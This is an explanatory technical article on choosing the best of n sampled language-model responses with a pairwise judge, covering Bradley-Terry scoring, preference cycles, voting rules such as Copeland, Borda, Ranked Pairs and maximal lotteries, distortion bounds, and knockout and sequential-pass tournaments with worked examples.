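# Choosing the best of n sampled responses with a judge that only compares pairs

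## Best-of-n sampling and judges that only compare

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a selection rule picks one of the n responses, and the user sees only that one. This helps because the model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so the responses differ and some are better than others.

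Most selection rules use a second model to score every response, then choose the one with the highest score. Others have only a judge that reads two responses at a time and picks the better one. Choosing one response out of n then takes some kind of tournament, and the result can depend on how the tournament is run, because the judge's preferences may not form a single ranking.

### Drawing a pool and scoring it

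Given a prompt x, a language model is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. In best-of-n sampling, this distribution is called the *reference policy*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe the standard method as drawing a *pool* of n responses independently from the reference policy, querying a reward model for a score r(x, y) on each, and returning the response with the highest score. A reward model that gives each response its own number is called a *scalar reward model*. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first.

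The number of responses to sample depends on how often the reference policy produces a good one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that if each draw is good with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) · ln(1/ε) draws are enough for the pool to contain a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. For a model that succeeds one time in five, 15 draws are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. The selection rule then determines whether a good response in the pool is chosen.

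The gains can be large. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser, sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one its reward model ranked highest. Human evaluators preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the reward model, a much more laborious procedure, the figure was 58%.

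*WebGPT* calls this method "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback usually use "rejection sampling" to mean drawing a batch of responses and keeping the best one or the best few. In statistics, the term means a different procedure, which accepts or discards each draw at random so that the accepted draws follow a chosen target distribution. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "rejection sampling" for fine-tuning a model on its own top-scoring responses and reserves "best-of-n" for selecting a response at the moment of answering, without changing the model.

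### What a score implies about comparisons

Scalar reward models mostly learn from comparisons in the first place. People see two responses to one prompt and mark the better one, and training looks for scores that make those choices likely. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here P(a ≻ b) is the probability that the judge, human or machine, prefers response a to response b. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a wins roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 points gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

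Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so any two of the comparisons among three responses determine the third. If a beats b at odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.9) and b beats c at odds of 3 to 2 (0.6), then a must beat c at odds of 27 to 2 (0.93). This is convenient for a scorer, because n scores determine every pairwise probability, but real preferences may not follow this rule.

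### Judges that read two responses

A *pairwise judge* takes a prompt and two responses and returns either a verdict on which response is better or a probability that one is better than the other. A *judge call* is one query about one ordered pair. The pair is ordered because the verdict can change when the same two responses swap places.

Some pairwise judges are trained models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on human comparisons. It takes the prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and outputs one of the two letters. The probability it assigns to the letter A is the estimate of P(a ≻ b). It matched held-out human choices about 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for assistant dialogue. Other designs replace the letter with a small classifier on top of the language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, observe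 that both kinds remain sensitive to the order of the responses, even after training on randomly shuffled pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a trained judge that outputs only a 1 or a 2, and selects from a pool of N responses using only those outputs.

The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) give an off-the-shelf model two candidate solutions and let it choose the first, the second or "no preference". They include the last option because two solutions may be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them would only add noise. They ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and toss a coin if the two verdicts disagree.

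A prompted judge can give a degree of confidence along with its verdict. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried several ways to get this from GPT-5. Asking the model directly for the probability that A is better gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for using the probabilities of its output tokens.

Scoring solutions one at a time is simpler than comparing them, but a wrong solution can read well alone and show its flaw only next to a solution that did the same step differently. Guan and Du use the analogy of an optometrist, who asks patients which of two lenses is clearer, not what their prescription should be. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that a score given in isolation has no reference set, so a 7 for one solution may not mean the same as a 7 for another. They add that models that grade solutions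 one by one tend to overrate plausible but wrong ones.

The clearest measurement comes from Landesberg, who had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways: by separate scores from 0 to 100, and by direct comparison with a tie allowed. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, because the model used only about twenty distinct values. Direct comparison tied on 3.9%. On pairs where both methods picked a winner, their accuracy was closer, with scoring matching the reference labels 75.2% of the time and comparison 81.1%. Most of the benefit of comparison therefore came from pairs on which the scores tied. The reference labels marked one response as better in 3,662 of those pairs, and direct comparison was right on 78.5% of them.

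Ties can substantially lower the quality of the response that best-of-n selects. If a judge gives the same score to four responses with true qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the selection is random, and its expected quality drops from 0.90 to about 0.74.

Comparison does not always beat scoring, though. In a stricter test by Landesberg, which compared every pair among four responses and counted the tokens used, comparison did worse than plain scoring. A judge that nearly always picks a winner may also do so when it has no stable preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two smaller GPT models that rated many pairs of responses almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The same models still picked winners when made to choose, and on questions with almost no score gap, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. The extra verdicts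 therefore contain some noise as well as information, and allowing ties would have exposed that noise.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The judge's verdicts on a pool of responses form a *preference matrix*, whose entry in row a and column b is P(a ≻ b). If the judge has no position bias, or if averaging over both orders removes it, the entry in row b and column a is 1 − P(a ≻ b), so one number describes each pair. Response a *beats* response b when P(a ≻ b) is above one half.

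Preferences are *transitive* if a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses a slightly stronger condition, under which a must also beat c when a beats b and b ties with c. A *cycle* is a failure of transitivity in which each response in a set beats the next and the last beats the first.

A judge's preferences can form a cycle even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a judge compares responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever is ahead on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. The judge therefore prefers A to B (ahead on accuracy and brevity), B to C (accuracy and clarity), and C to A (clarity and brevity). *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles with GPT-4-Turbo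 as the judge, and more of them when the systems being compared were close in quality.

No scalar score can represent a cycle. Suppose a higher score always means a win probability above one half:

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

The argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, so replacing σ with a different curve, using a larger reward model or adding training data would not help. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences. A model that gave each response a vector instead of a single number reached almost perfect accuracy on the same data.

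A pool of four responses is enough to show the difficulty. In the example below, each entry is the probability that the judge prefers the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **C** | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.95 |
| **D** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | – |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. D is the weak response and loses to all the others, narrowly to A and heavily to C. The probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C are 0.9 and 0.6, the same as in the chain of odds above. Under Bradley-Terry, they imply that A beats C with probability 0.93, but the probability in the table is 0.40.

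Each judge call is only one draw from these probabilities. Even D wins 40% of calls against A. If a procedure calls the judge once on each of the three pairs among A, B and C, and the calls are independent, the verdicts form a cycle about 34% of the time. Otherwise they give a consistent ranking, though not always the same one.

Liu and colleagues turn their trained judge's comparisons into scores. They give a baseline response a score of 0 and score every other response by the logarithm of its odds of beating the baseline. If Bradley-Terry held, changing the baseline would shift all the scores by the same amount and preserve their order. In this table, changing the baseline changes the winner. With D as the baseline, C wins with a score of 2.94, ahead of B at 1.39 and A at 0.41. With B as the baseline, A wins, and with C as the baseline, B wins. In practice, they use a random response from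 the reference policy as the baseline, so for a pool like this, chance would decide which response the user gets.

Filling in the table also takes more calls than scoring each response. A scalar reward model needs four calls, one per response. The table has six pairs, which take six calls, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For a pool of 64 responses, the comparison is 64 scores against 2,016 pairs. A selection rule has to determine which of the four responses to return and how many judge calls to use to find it.

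## Which response counts as best when preferences form a cycle

A cycle can arise even when the judge makes no mistakes, as in the earlier example of accuracy, clarity and brevity. Each criterion ranks the responses consistently, and the cycle comes from combining the three rankings by majority. Asking the judge again would not remove the cycle, so a selection rule has to choose a response despite it.

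The same thing can happen when the rankings come from people. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which three people score three responses:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **Response 2** | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **Response 3** | 3 | 5 | 7 |

People 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, people 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and people 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. Each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority. Averaging the scores does not identify a best response, because every response averages 5. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a rule that returns one fixed response has to break such a cycle somewhere. A majority prefers another response to whichever one the rule returns.

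### Cycles between models

Munos and colleagues use the same nine numbers to show that preferences between policies can form a cycle even when the individual responses have a clear order. Policy 1 produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy 2 produces 1, 6 or 8, and policy 3 produces 3, 5 or 7. The higher number always wins. Policies 1 and 2 can produce nine equally likely pairs, and policy 1 wins five of them, because its 9 beats all three of policy 2's numbers and its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. By the same count, policy 2 beats policy 3 and policy 3 beats policy 1, each with probability 5/9. The example is a version of an old puzzle about dice.

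This cycle matters when choosing which of the three models to deploy, but it causes no difficulty for best-of-n. The highest number in any pool drawn from these policies beats every lower number in the pool, and a scalar reward model could find it. So a cycle in the win rates of three models is not evidence that the judge has cyclic preferences over responses. In the example with three people, by contrast, the responses themselves form the cycle, and the selection rule has to deal with it.

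### Counting wins

The choice is easiest when one response beats every other response head to head. That response is called the *Condorcet winner*. The four-response pool from the previous section has none, because A, B and C each lose once in their cycle and D loses to all three.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences into a decision, has several rules for choosing a winner when preferences form a cycle. Hervé Moulin compared some of them in a 1986 article, *Choosing from a Tournament*, and Jean-François Laslier devoted a book to them in 1997.

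One of the simplest rules goes back to a 1951 proposal by Arthur Copeland. A response's *Copeland score* is the number of other responses it beats head to head, and the rule returns the response with the highest score. If there is a Condorcet winner, it beats all n − 1 others and no other response can match its score, so the Copeland rule returns it. Applying the rule only requires finding out which response in each pair is more likely to win.

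In the four-response pool, however, A, B and C all score 2 and D scores 0, so the rule needs a tie-break. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) defines the Copeland rule with an order of the candidates, fixed in advance, that settles all ties. For responses sampled from one model, there is usually no good reason to prefer one order to another.

Ties are common because the Copeland score does not use the size of a win. C beats D with probability 0.95 and A beats D with probability 0.60, but each win adds one point. A small change in a probability near one half can also have a large effect. If the probability that A beats C rose from 0.49 to 0.51, A would become the Condorcet winner.

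The *top cycle* is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside the set. In this pool, it is {A, B, C}. No smaller set works, because each of the three loses to one of the others. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only member of the top cycle.

A *king* is a response that beats every other response either directly or through one intermediate response. A is a king because it beats B and D directly and reaches C through B. B reaches A through C, and C reaches B through A, so they are kings too. D is not a king because it beats nothing.

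The top cycle and the kings are the same here, but they can differ. Aazami and Bray (2025) work through an election with four candidates in *p-Orderings*, called W, X, Y and Z below. Each entry is the number of votes by which the row candidate beats the column candidate.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | – | 1 | 11 | −7 |
| **X** | −1 | – | 5 | 3 |
| **Y** | −11 | −5 | – | 9 |
| **Z** | 7 | −3 | −9 | – |

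W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, so all four are in the top cycle. But Y is a poor choice, because X beats Y and also beats Z, the only response Y beats. Y cannot reach X within two steps, so it is not a king, while W, X and Z are. A large top cycle can therefore contain poor choices, and restricting the choice to kings removes some of them.

If no pair is tied, a Copeland winner is always a king. Suppose that a response w has the highest Copeland score but cannot reach some response b within two steps. Then b beats both w and everything that w beats, so b has at least one more win than w. This contradicts w having the highest score.

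The top cycle and the set of kings can each contain several responses, so neither determines which one to show the user. They are more useful as minimum standards for procedures that need fewer comparisons, such as knockouts, which may return different members depending on the bracket.

### Counting margins

A response's *average win rate* is the mean probability that it is preferred to each of its opponents. Voting theorists call this the Borda score. It uses the size of each win, so exact ties are rare. With four responses, each average is the sum of a row of the preference matrix divided by three. After D is removed, it is the sum of the remaining entries divided by two.

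| | Sum with D | Average with D | Sum without D | Average without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.90 | 0.63 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| **B** | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **C** | 1.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **D** | 0.65 | 0.22 | – | – |

Removing D from the pool changes the winner from C to A, although A, B and C are unchanged and no sensible rule would return D, which loses to all of them. C was ahead only because it beats D 95% of the time, compared with 60% for A. Without D, A's large win over B matters most.

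In best-of-n, the pool is a random sample, so whether the user gets A or C can depend on whether the reference policy happens to produce a response like D. Discarding weak responses with a filter that takes little compute, then comparing the win rates of the rest, can also lead to a different choice than comparing win rates across the whole pool.

Extra copies of a response can have the same effect as weak responses. If the pool contains two copies of B, and the judge is indifferent between them, A's sum rises to 2.80 and C's only to 2.35, so A wins. Language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to one prompt tend to be paraphrases of a few answers. The number of paraphrases in a pool then affects the winner, even if that number has nothing to do with quality. The Copeland rule has the same problem. A second copy of B gives A three wins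 and breaks its tie with B and C.

The average win rate is a reasonable criterion if the system should maximise the probability that a response would beat a new one from the same model. The opponents in the pool come from the reference policy, so a response's average win rate estimates that probability. Weak responses should then count in proportion to how often the model produces them, and deleting D would be a mistake because it makes the remaining pool unrepresentative. The estimate is rough for a small pool, however, and one unusual response can shift it a lot.

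According to Halpern and colleagues, the rule also favours broadly acceptable options over options that some people like strongly and others dislike. This can help when a response has to suit many users, but critics object that the rule tends to select bland responses over distinctive ones. A scalar reward model fitted to comparisons can have the same tendency, because under ideal conditions its scores rank responses by win rate.

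The average win rate can also fail to select a Condorcet winner, even when there is no cycle. Suppose that response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.95. Copeland returns response 1, the Condorcet winner. The win-rate rule returns response 2, because its win probabilities add up to 1.40 and those of response 1 add up to only 1.10. Choosing response 2 is acceptable if a large margin indicates a large difference in quality, but not if only the direction of each preference can be trusted.

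### Rankings that keep the largest margins

Some rules use the size of each win but are less affected by weak responses. Ranked Pairs, a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman, goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept.

In the election among W, X, Y and Z, Ranked Pairs first keeps W's win over Y (11 votes) and Y's win over Z (9). It drops the next result, Z's win over W (7), because that would complete a cycle. It keeps the remaining results, X over Y, X over Z and W over X, because they create no cycle. The final order is W, X, Y, Z, so W wins.

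The win-rate rule picks a different winner, X. Ranking candidates by the sum of their margins gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, and the sums are 5 for W, 7 for X, −7 for Y and −5 for Z. Removing even the lowest-ranked candidate can change the winner. Without Y, the sums become −6 for W, 2 for X and 4 for Z. Z moves from third place to first because its 9-vote loss to Y no longer counts.

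Aazami and Bray note that under Ranked Pairs, removing the last-place candidate never changes the winner, which rules out part of this problem. A candidate that loses to all the others always finishes last, so deleting a response like D cannot change the winner. Adding exact copies of a candidate also cannot take the win away from the original winner and its copies. But removing Y, which finished third, does change the winner. The remaining candidates W, X and Z form a cycle, and Ranked Pairs now drops W's one-vote win over X, so X wins.

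Ranked Pairs belongs to a family of rules that choose the ranking that least contradicts the head-to-head results. For any ranking, Aazami and Bray take the margins of the results that contradict it, raise each to a power p and add them up. The best ranking has the smallest sum. As p approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of contradictions, which gives the Slater rule. With p = 1, the sum is the total of the margins, which gives the Kemeny-Young rule. If all the margins are different and none is zero, every sufficiently large p gives the same ranking as Ranked Pairs. All three rules choose W in the election above.

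In the pool of A, B, C and D, these rules do not pick a single winner. B beats C by the same margin as C beats A, and these are the two weakest links in the cycle. Ranked Pairs and Kemeny-Young can drop either link, so they leave A and C tied and exclude B. Slater leaves all three tied.

### Choosing at random

When every fixed choice loses to some other response, a system can choose at random with carefully set probabilities. Let the *margin* of response a over response b be

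M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a)

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution p over the pool whose expected margin against every response is zero or more. This means no response beats a random draw from p more than half the time, counting ties as half a win. In a cycle, no single response meets this condition.

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the judge's preference decides who wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it. Machine learning researchers later arrived at the same solution and called it the von Neumann winner. If one response is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always returns it. Almost all preference matrices have exactly one maximal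 lottery, but exact ties can produce several.

For a cycle of three responses, the solution is simple. Each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two:

- A: the margin of B over C is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20
- B: the margin of C over A is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20
- C: the margin of A over B is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

These add up to 1.20, so the probabilities are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. D gets 0. To check the result, take each response in turn and compute the probability that it beats a random draw from the lottery, counting a response as winning half the time against itself:

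- A: 1/6 × 0.50 + 1/6 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.50
- B: 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.50 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.50
- C: 1/6 × 0.60 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.50 = 0.50
- D: 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 2/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

A, B and C break even, and D does worse. C has the largest share because it beats A, whose heavy win over B makes it the most dangerous opponent.

Removing D does not change the lottery, because deleting a response that has zero probability leaves a maximal lottery unchanged. In the election between W, X, Y and Z, the probabilities are 3/11, 7/11, 0 and 1/11, so removing Y has no effect, although it changed the winner under both the win-rate rule and Ranked Pairs. Adding exact copies of a response is also harmless, because they share the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can alter the lottery, however close the copy is.

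Munos and colleagues give another argument for randomising. They describe a population with three groups of nearly equal size, whose combined preferences over three responses form a cycle. A fitted scalar reward ranks response 1 highest if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and response 2 highest if it is slightly larger. A small difference in who took part can therefore change a fixed choice completely, while the lottery's probabilities stay close to one third each.

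A lottery can return different responses from the same pool. Two independent draws from the lottery (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0) return the same response with probability 1/36 + 1/36 + 16/36 = 1/2. This is awkward when a system has to be reproducible, or when a developer wants to know why a user received a certain response.

The guarantee also applies only before the draw. The lottery returns B one time in six, even though the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.90. A user who receives B doesn't benefit from the lottery being balanced on average. The argument for randomising is stronger when a system answers many similar prompts and the average result matters more than any one response.

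### How much utility a rule can lose

The rules above take the judge's preferences as given and differ over how to combine them. Another way to compare them is to suppose that each response has some real value to each person, and to ask how much of that value a rule can lose because it only sees comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, and Alipour and Goyal use this approach. Both assume that every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate and prefers a to b with probability

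σ(β · (u(a) − u(b)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate set of utilities for each person. A higher β means less noise, so people choose their better option more reliably. The *distortion* of a rule is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means that the rule's choice always has at least a fifth of the highest average utility available.

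Gölz and colleagues had shown that the distortion of the win-rate rule is at most of order β². Alipour and Goyal improved this in 2026 and proved that the Copeland rule satisfies the same bound:

distortion ≤ β · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They assume that β is at least 1, that the number of voters grows without limit, and that people's full rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. For a maximal lottery, the bound is half as large. The table shows the formulas' results for three noise levels. The second column is the probability that a person prefers the better of two responses whose utilities differ by 0.2.

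| β | Chance of preferring the better response | Share of best utility secured by Copeland or win rate | Share secured by a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 10% | 20% |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable. When choices are noisy, the share of people who choose a response partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. That information disappears when choices are nearly perfect, because a person who barely prefers a to b votes the same way as a person who strongly prefers it.

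The proof for Copeland relies on the fact that its winner is a king. Let W be the Copeland winner and B the candidate with the highest average utility. If W beats B directly, an earlier result for two candidates gives a ratio of at most half the bound. Otherwise, some candidate Y loses to W and beats B, and there are two possibilities:

- If Y has at least half the utility of B, applying the two-candidate result to W and Y gives the full bound.
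- If Y has less than half the utility of B, Alipour and Goyal compare W and B with an imaginary candidate that everyone values at zero. B would get clearly more votes against Y than this candidate, because its utility is much higher than Y's. B still gets no more than half of the votes against Y, and W gets at least half. W must therefore also do clearly better than the imaginary candidate, which is only possible if its own utility is not too small.

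Nothing else about the Copeland score enters the argument, so the same bound should hold for any rule that always returns a king.

The bound does not depend on the number of candidates, which is useful when a pool contains 64 responses. A rule that counts only first choices can get worse as the pool grows, because several similar good candidates split the vote and let a weaker one win.

The upper bounds for Copeland and win rate are also nearly the best possible, because for large β each rule has a distortion close to β in some populations. Alipour and Goyal's example for Copeland is a cycle of three candidates in which each has one win and the tie-break happens to choose a candidate with very low utility. Most voters prefer that candidate to one of its rivals, but only slightly, and Copeland counts this as a full win.

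Alipour and Goyal show that any fixed rule that uses only who beats whom, or margins rounded to a set precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 in some population when β is large, compared with about β/2 for the lottery. Their argument uses a symmetrical cycle of three candidates, which gives the rule no basis for telling them apart. Whichever candidate the rule picks is the bad one in some population, whereas a lottery would pick the good one a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a distortion below β/2 when each person provides only one comparison.

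These results do not show whether Copeland or average win rate (the Borda rule) is better, because the two have the same upper bound and nearly the same worst cases. Donald Saari and Mathias Risse debated the rules in a long series of papers, with Saari defending Borda and Risse defending Copeland. Copeland does better in a related model where a candidate's value depends on its distance from each voter, but Alipour and Goyal conclude that neither rule dominates the other under their assumptions.

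They also point out a weakness of distortion as a measure. Distortion is a ratio of utilities, while people in the model respond to differences in utility. If two responses have utilities of 0.03 and 0.01 for everyone, then with β = 5 the worse one still gets about 47.5% of the votes. Choosing it gives a distortion of 3, although the loss in utility is only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorems concern a large population of voters, but a pool usually has one judge. Applying the bounds to best-of-n therefore requires assuming that the judge's probability that a beats b equals the share of users who would prefer a. A preference model trained on comparisons from many people is meant to estimate roughly this share. When a prompted language model is uncertain about a mathematical proof, its probability instead comes from uncertainty about which proof is correct, even though users agree on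 the value of a correct one.

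## Knockouts and sequential passes

With 64 responses, a rule that counts wins or margins needs the judge's preference on all 2,016 pairs. A knockout or a sequential pass picks a response after 63 comparisons. Both skip most of the pairs, so the result can depend on which pairs the judge compares.

### How the two procedures work

A *knockout* is a single-elimination bracket:

1. Shuffle the pool and put the responses into pairs. If the number is odd, the leftover response goes straight to the next round (a *bye*).
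2. Have the judge compare the two responses in each pair, and drop the loser.
3. Repeat with the remaining responses until only one is left, and return it.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) uses this procedure to grade exam answers and translations. The judge scores both responses in a pair, and the response with the higher score advances. If they tie, the second response in the pair advances, so a judge that often gives ties will favour whichever responses the shuffle put second. Sandan and colleagues also test a version that runs every match in both orders and averages the scores, which doubles the number of judge calls.

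In a knockout with five responses, the first round has two matches and a bye, the second has one match and a bye, and the third has one match. The same response can get both byes and then win the pool with a single comparison. Giving out all the byes in the first round prevents this. Three responses skip that round while the other two play each other. The remaining four then play an ordinary bracket, so the winner needs at least two wins.

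A *sequential pass* goes through the pool once:

1. Shuffle the pool and make the first response the favourite.
2. Compare the favourite with the next response. If the judge prefers the newcomer, it becomes the favourite.
3. Continue to the end of the pool and return the favourite.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses this procedure for all its best-of-n results with pairwise judges. Its judge cannot declare a tie and always sees the favourite first, so position bias consistently helps either the favourite or the newcomers, depending on which position it favours.

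Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, call the same pass "a single bubble sort run" and use it to choose among the outputs of 11 language models. Each comparison combines the judge's verdicts from both orders, so the pass takes 20 judge calls, compared with 110 for judging every pair in both orders.

Both procedures use exactly n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison removes one response and the procedure ends when one is left. A bye removes no response, so it doesn't change the count.

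Knockouts and sequential passes differ in how long they take. The matches within a knockout round do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Each round halves the number of responses, rounding up, so a knockout takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, or six for a pool of 64. A sequential pass over the same pool takes 63 comparisons, which must run one after another because each involves the winner of the previous one. If a judge call takes two seconds, the knockout finishes in 12 seconds and the pass in just over two minutes. However, the pass can start as soon as the model has produced two responses, and if it has to stop early, it can return the current winner.

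### What a cycle leaves intact

Suppose for now that the judge is deterministic: of two responses, it always picks the one with a win probability above one half, whatever their order. *Winner Determination in Sequential Majority Voting* (Lang, Pini and colleagues, 2007) uses binary trees to represent procedures like knockouts and sequential passes. Each response starts at the end of a branch, and the winner of each comparison moves one step towards the root. A knockout is a balanced tree and a sequential pass is a very lopsided one, so results that hold for every binary tree apply to both.

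A Condorcet winner always wins. It beats every opponent it could meet, so nothing can remove it.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the result still comes from the top cycle. Every member of the top cycle beats every response outside it, so a member can only lose to another member, which stays in. The last response left must therefore be a member. In the pool of A, B, C and D, this rules out D.

No stronger guarantee holds for all binary trees. Lang and colleagues cite an older theorem that any member of the top cycle wins under some tree. This is easy to show for the sequential pass when there are no ties. A top cycle with three or more responses can be arranged in a circle in which each response beats the next. If the pass goes backwards round the circle, every newcomer beats the current favourite, so whichever response comes last wins. Responses from outside the top cycle can go first,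 where they cannot affect the result.

The earlier election among W, X, Y and Z shows how poor the winner can be. W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, Y beats only Z, and Z beats only W. If the pass takes them in the order X, W, Z, Y, then W replaces X, Z replaces W, and Y replaces Z. Y wins after being compared only with Z, although it loses to both W and X and is not a king.

A knockout does better here because a response must win two matches to take a four-response bracket, and Y and Z can each win only one. W wins two of the three possible brackets and X wins the other. In a sequential pass, averaged over all possible orders, W wins 42% of the time, X and Z 25% each, and Y 8%.

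In larger pools, a knockout can also return a response that is not a king. Take eight responses K, P1, P2, P3, P4, Q1, Q2 and R, with these preferences:

- K beats the four P responses.
- Each P response beats Q1 and Q2.
- Q1 and Q2 both beat K.
- R beats every response except Q1.

R wins six of its seven comparisons, and it beats K and everything that K beats. But suppose the first round pairs K with P1, P3 with P4, P2 with Q2, and Q1 with R. Q1 knocks out R, and then P2 knocks out Q1. K beats P1, the winner of P3 against P4, and finally P2, so K wins the bracket without meeting R, Q1 or Q2. The proof of the distortion bound for the Copeland rule relied on the winner being a king, so it does not carry over to knockouts or sequential passes.

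The winner of a knockout among eight responses has beaten only three of the other seven, and it might lose to all four that it was never compared with. In a pool of 64, the winner has beaten six of the other 63.

Neither procedure can reveal a cycle in the judge's preferences. Each response leaves after its first loss, so the verdicts from a single run cannot form a cycle. The last member of the cycle to lose would have to lose to a response that had already left. The verdicts therefore always fit a consistent ranking, even when a comparison that was not made would have completed a cycle.

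### How the draw decides the winner

A pool of four responses has three possible brackets. With the pool of A, B, C and D and a deterministic judge, each one has a different winner:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A–C | C |
| A–C and B–D | C–B | B |
| A–D and B–C | A–B | A |

The draw alone decides which of the three responses in the cycle wins, because the one that meets D in the first round always wins the knockout. It beats D while its two rivals play each other. The rival that would beat it loses that match, so it meets the other rival in the final and wins. No winner can beat both its rivals, since each response in the cycle loses to one of the other two.

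D never wins, but its opponent effectively gets a bye. Deleting D does not help, because one of the three remaining responses then gets a real bye and wins.

The sequential pass has the same problem. Whichever of A, B and C comes last in the order wins. If A and B come first, A becomes the favourite and then loses to C, and the other two cases work the same way. D makes no difference wherever it appears.

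As with the Copeland score, only the direction of each preference matters here, not its size.

### One random judgment per match

Suppose instead that each match uses one random judgment with the probabilities from the preference matrix. In the bracket A–B and C–D, A has to beat B and then beat whichever response wins the other match:

0.90 × (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.369

The same calculation for the other responses and brackets gives these winning probabilities:

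| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bracket A–B, C–D** | 0.369 | 0.061 | 0.551 | 0.019 |
| **Bracket A–C, B–D** | 0.336 | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.038 |
| **Bracket A–D, B–C** | 0.420 | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.056 |
| **Knockout, random bracket** | 0.375 | 0.203 | 0.384 | 0.038 |
| **Sequential pass, random order** | 0.370 | 0.192 | 0.367 | 0.072 |

The draw still matters a lot, since B wins 6% of the time in one bracket and 32% in another. C does best when it meets D first, as it did with the deterministic judge, but A now leads in the other two brackets. Margins also have some influence. Over all brackets, B wins less often than A or C because it has only a 10% chance of beating A.

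Even D can now win, and it does so almost twice as often in a sequential pass as in a knockout. In a four-response knockout, D always has to win two comparisons, but when it comes last in a pass it has to win only one, which it does about 24% of the time.

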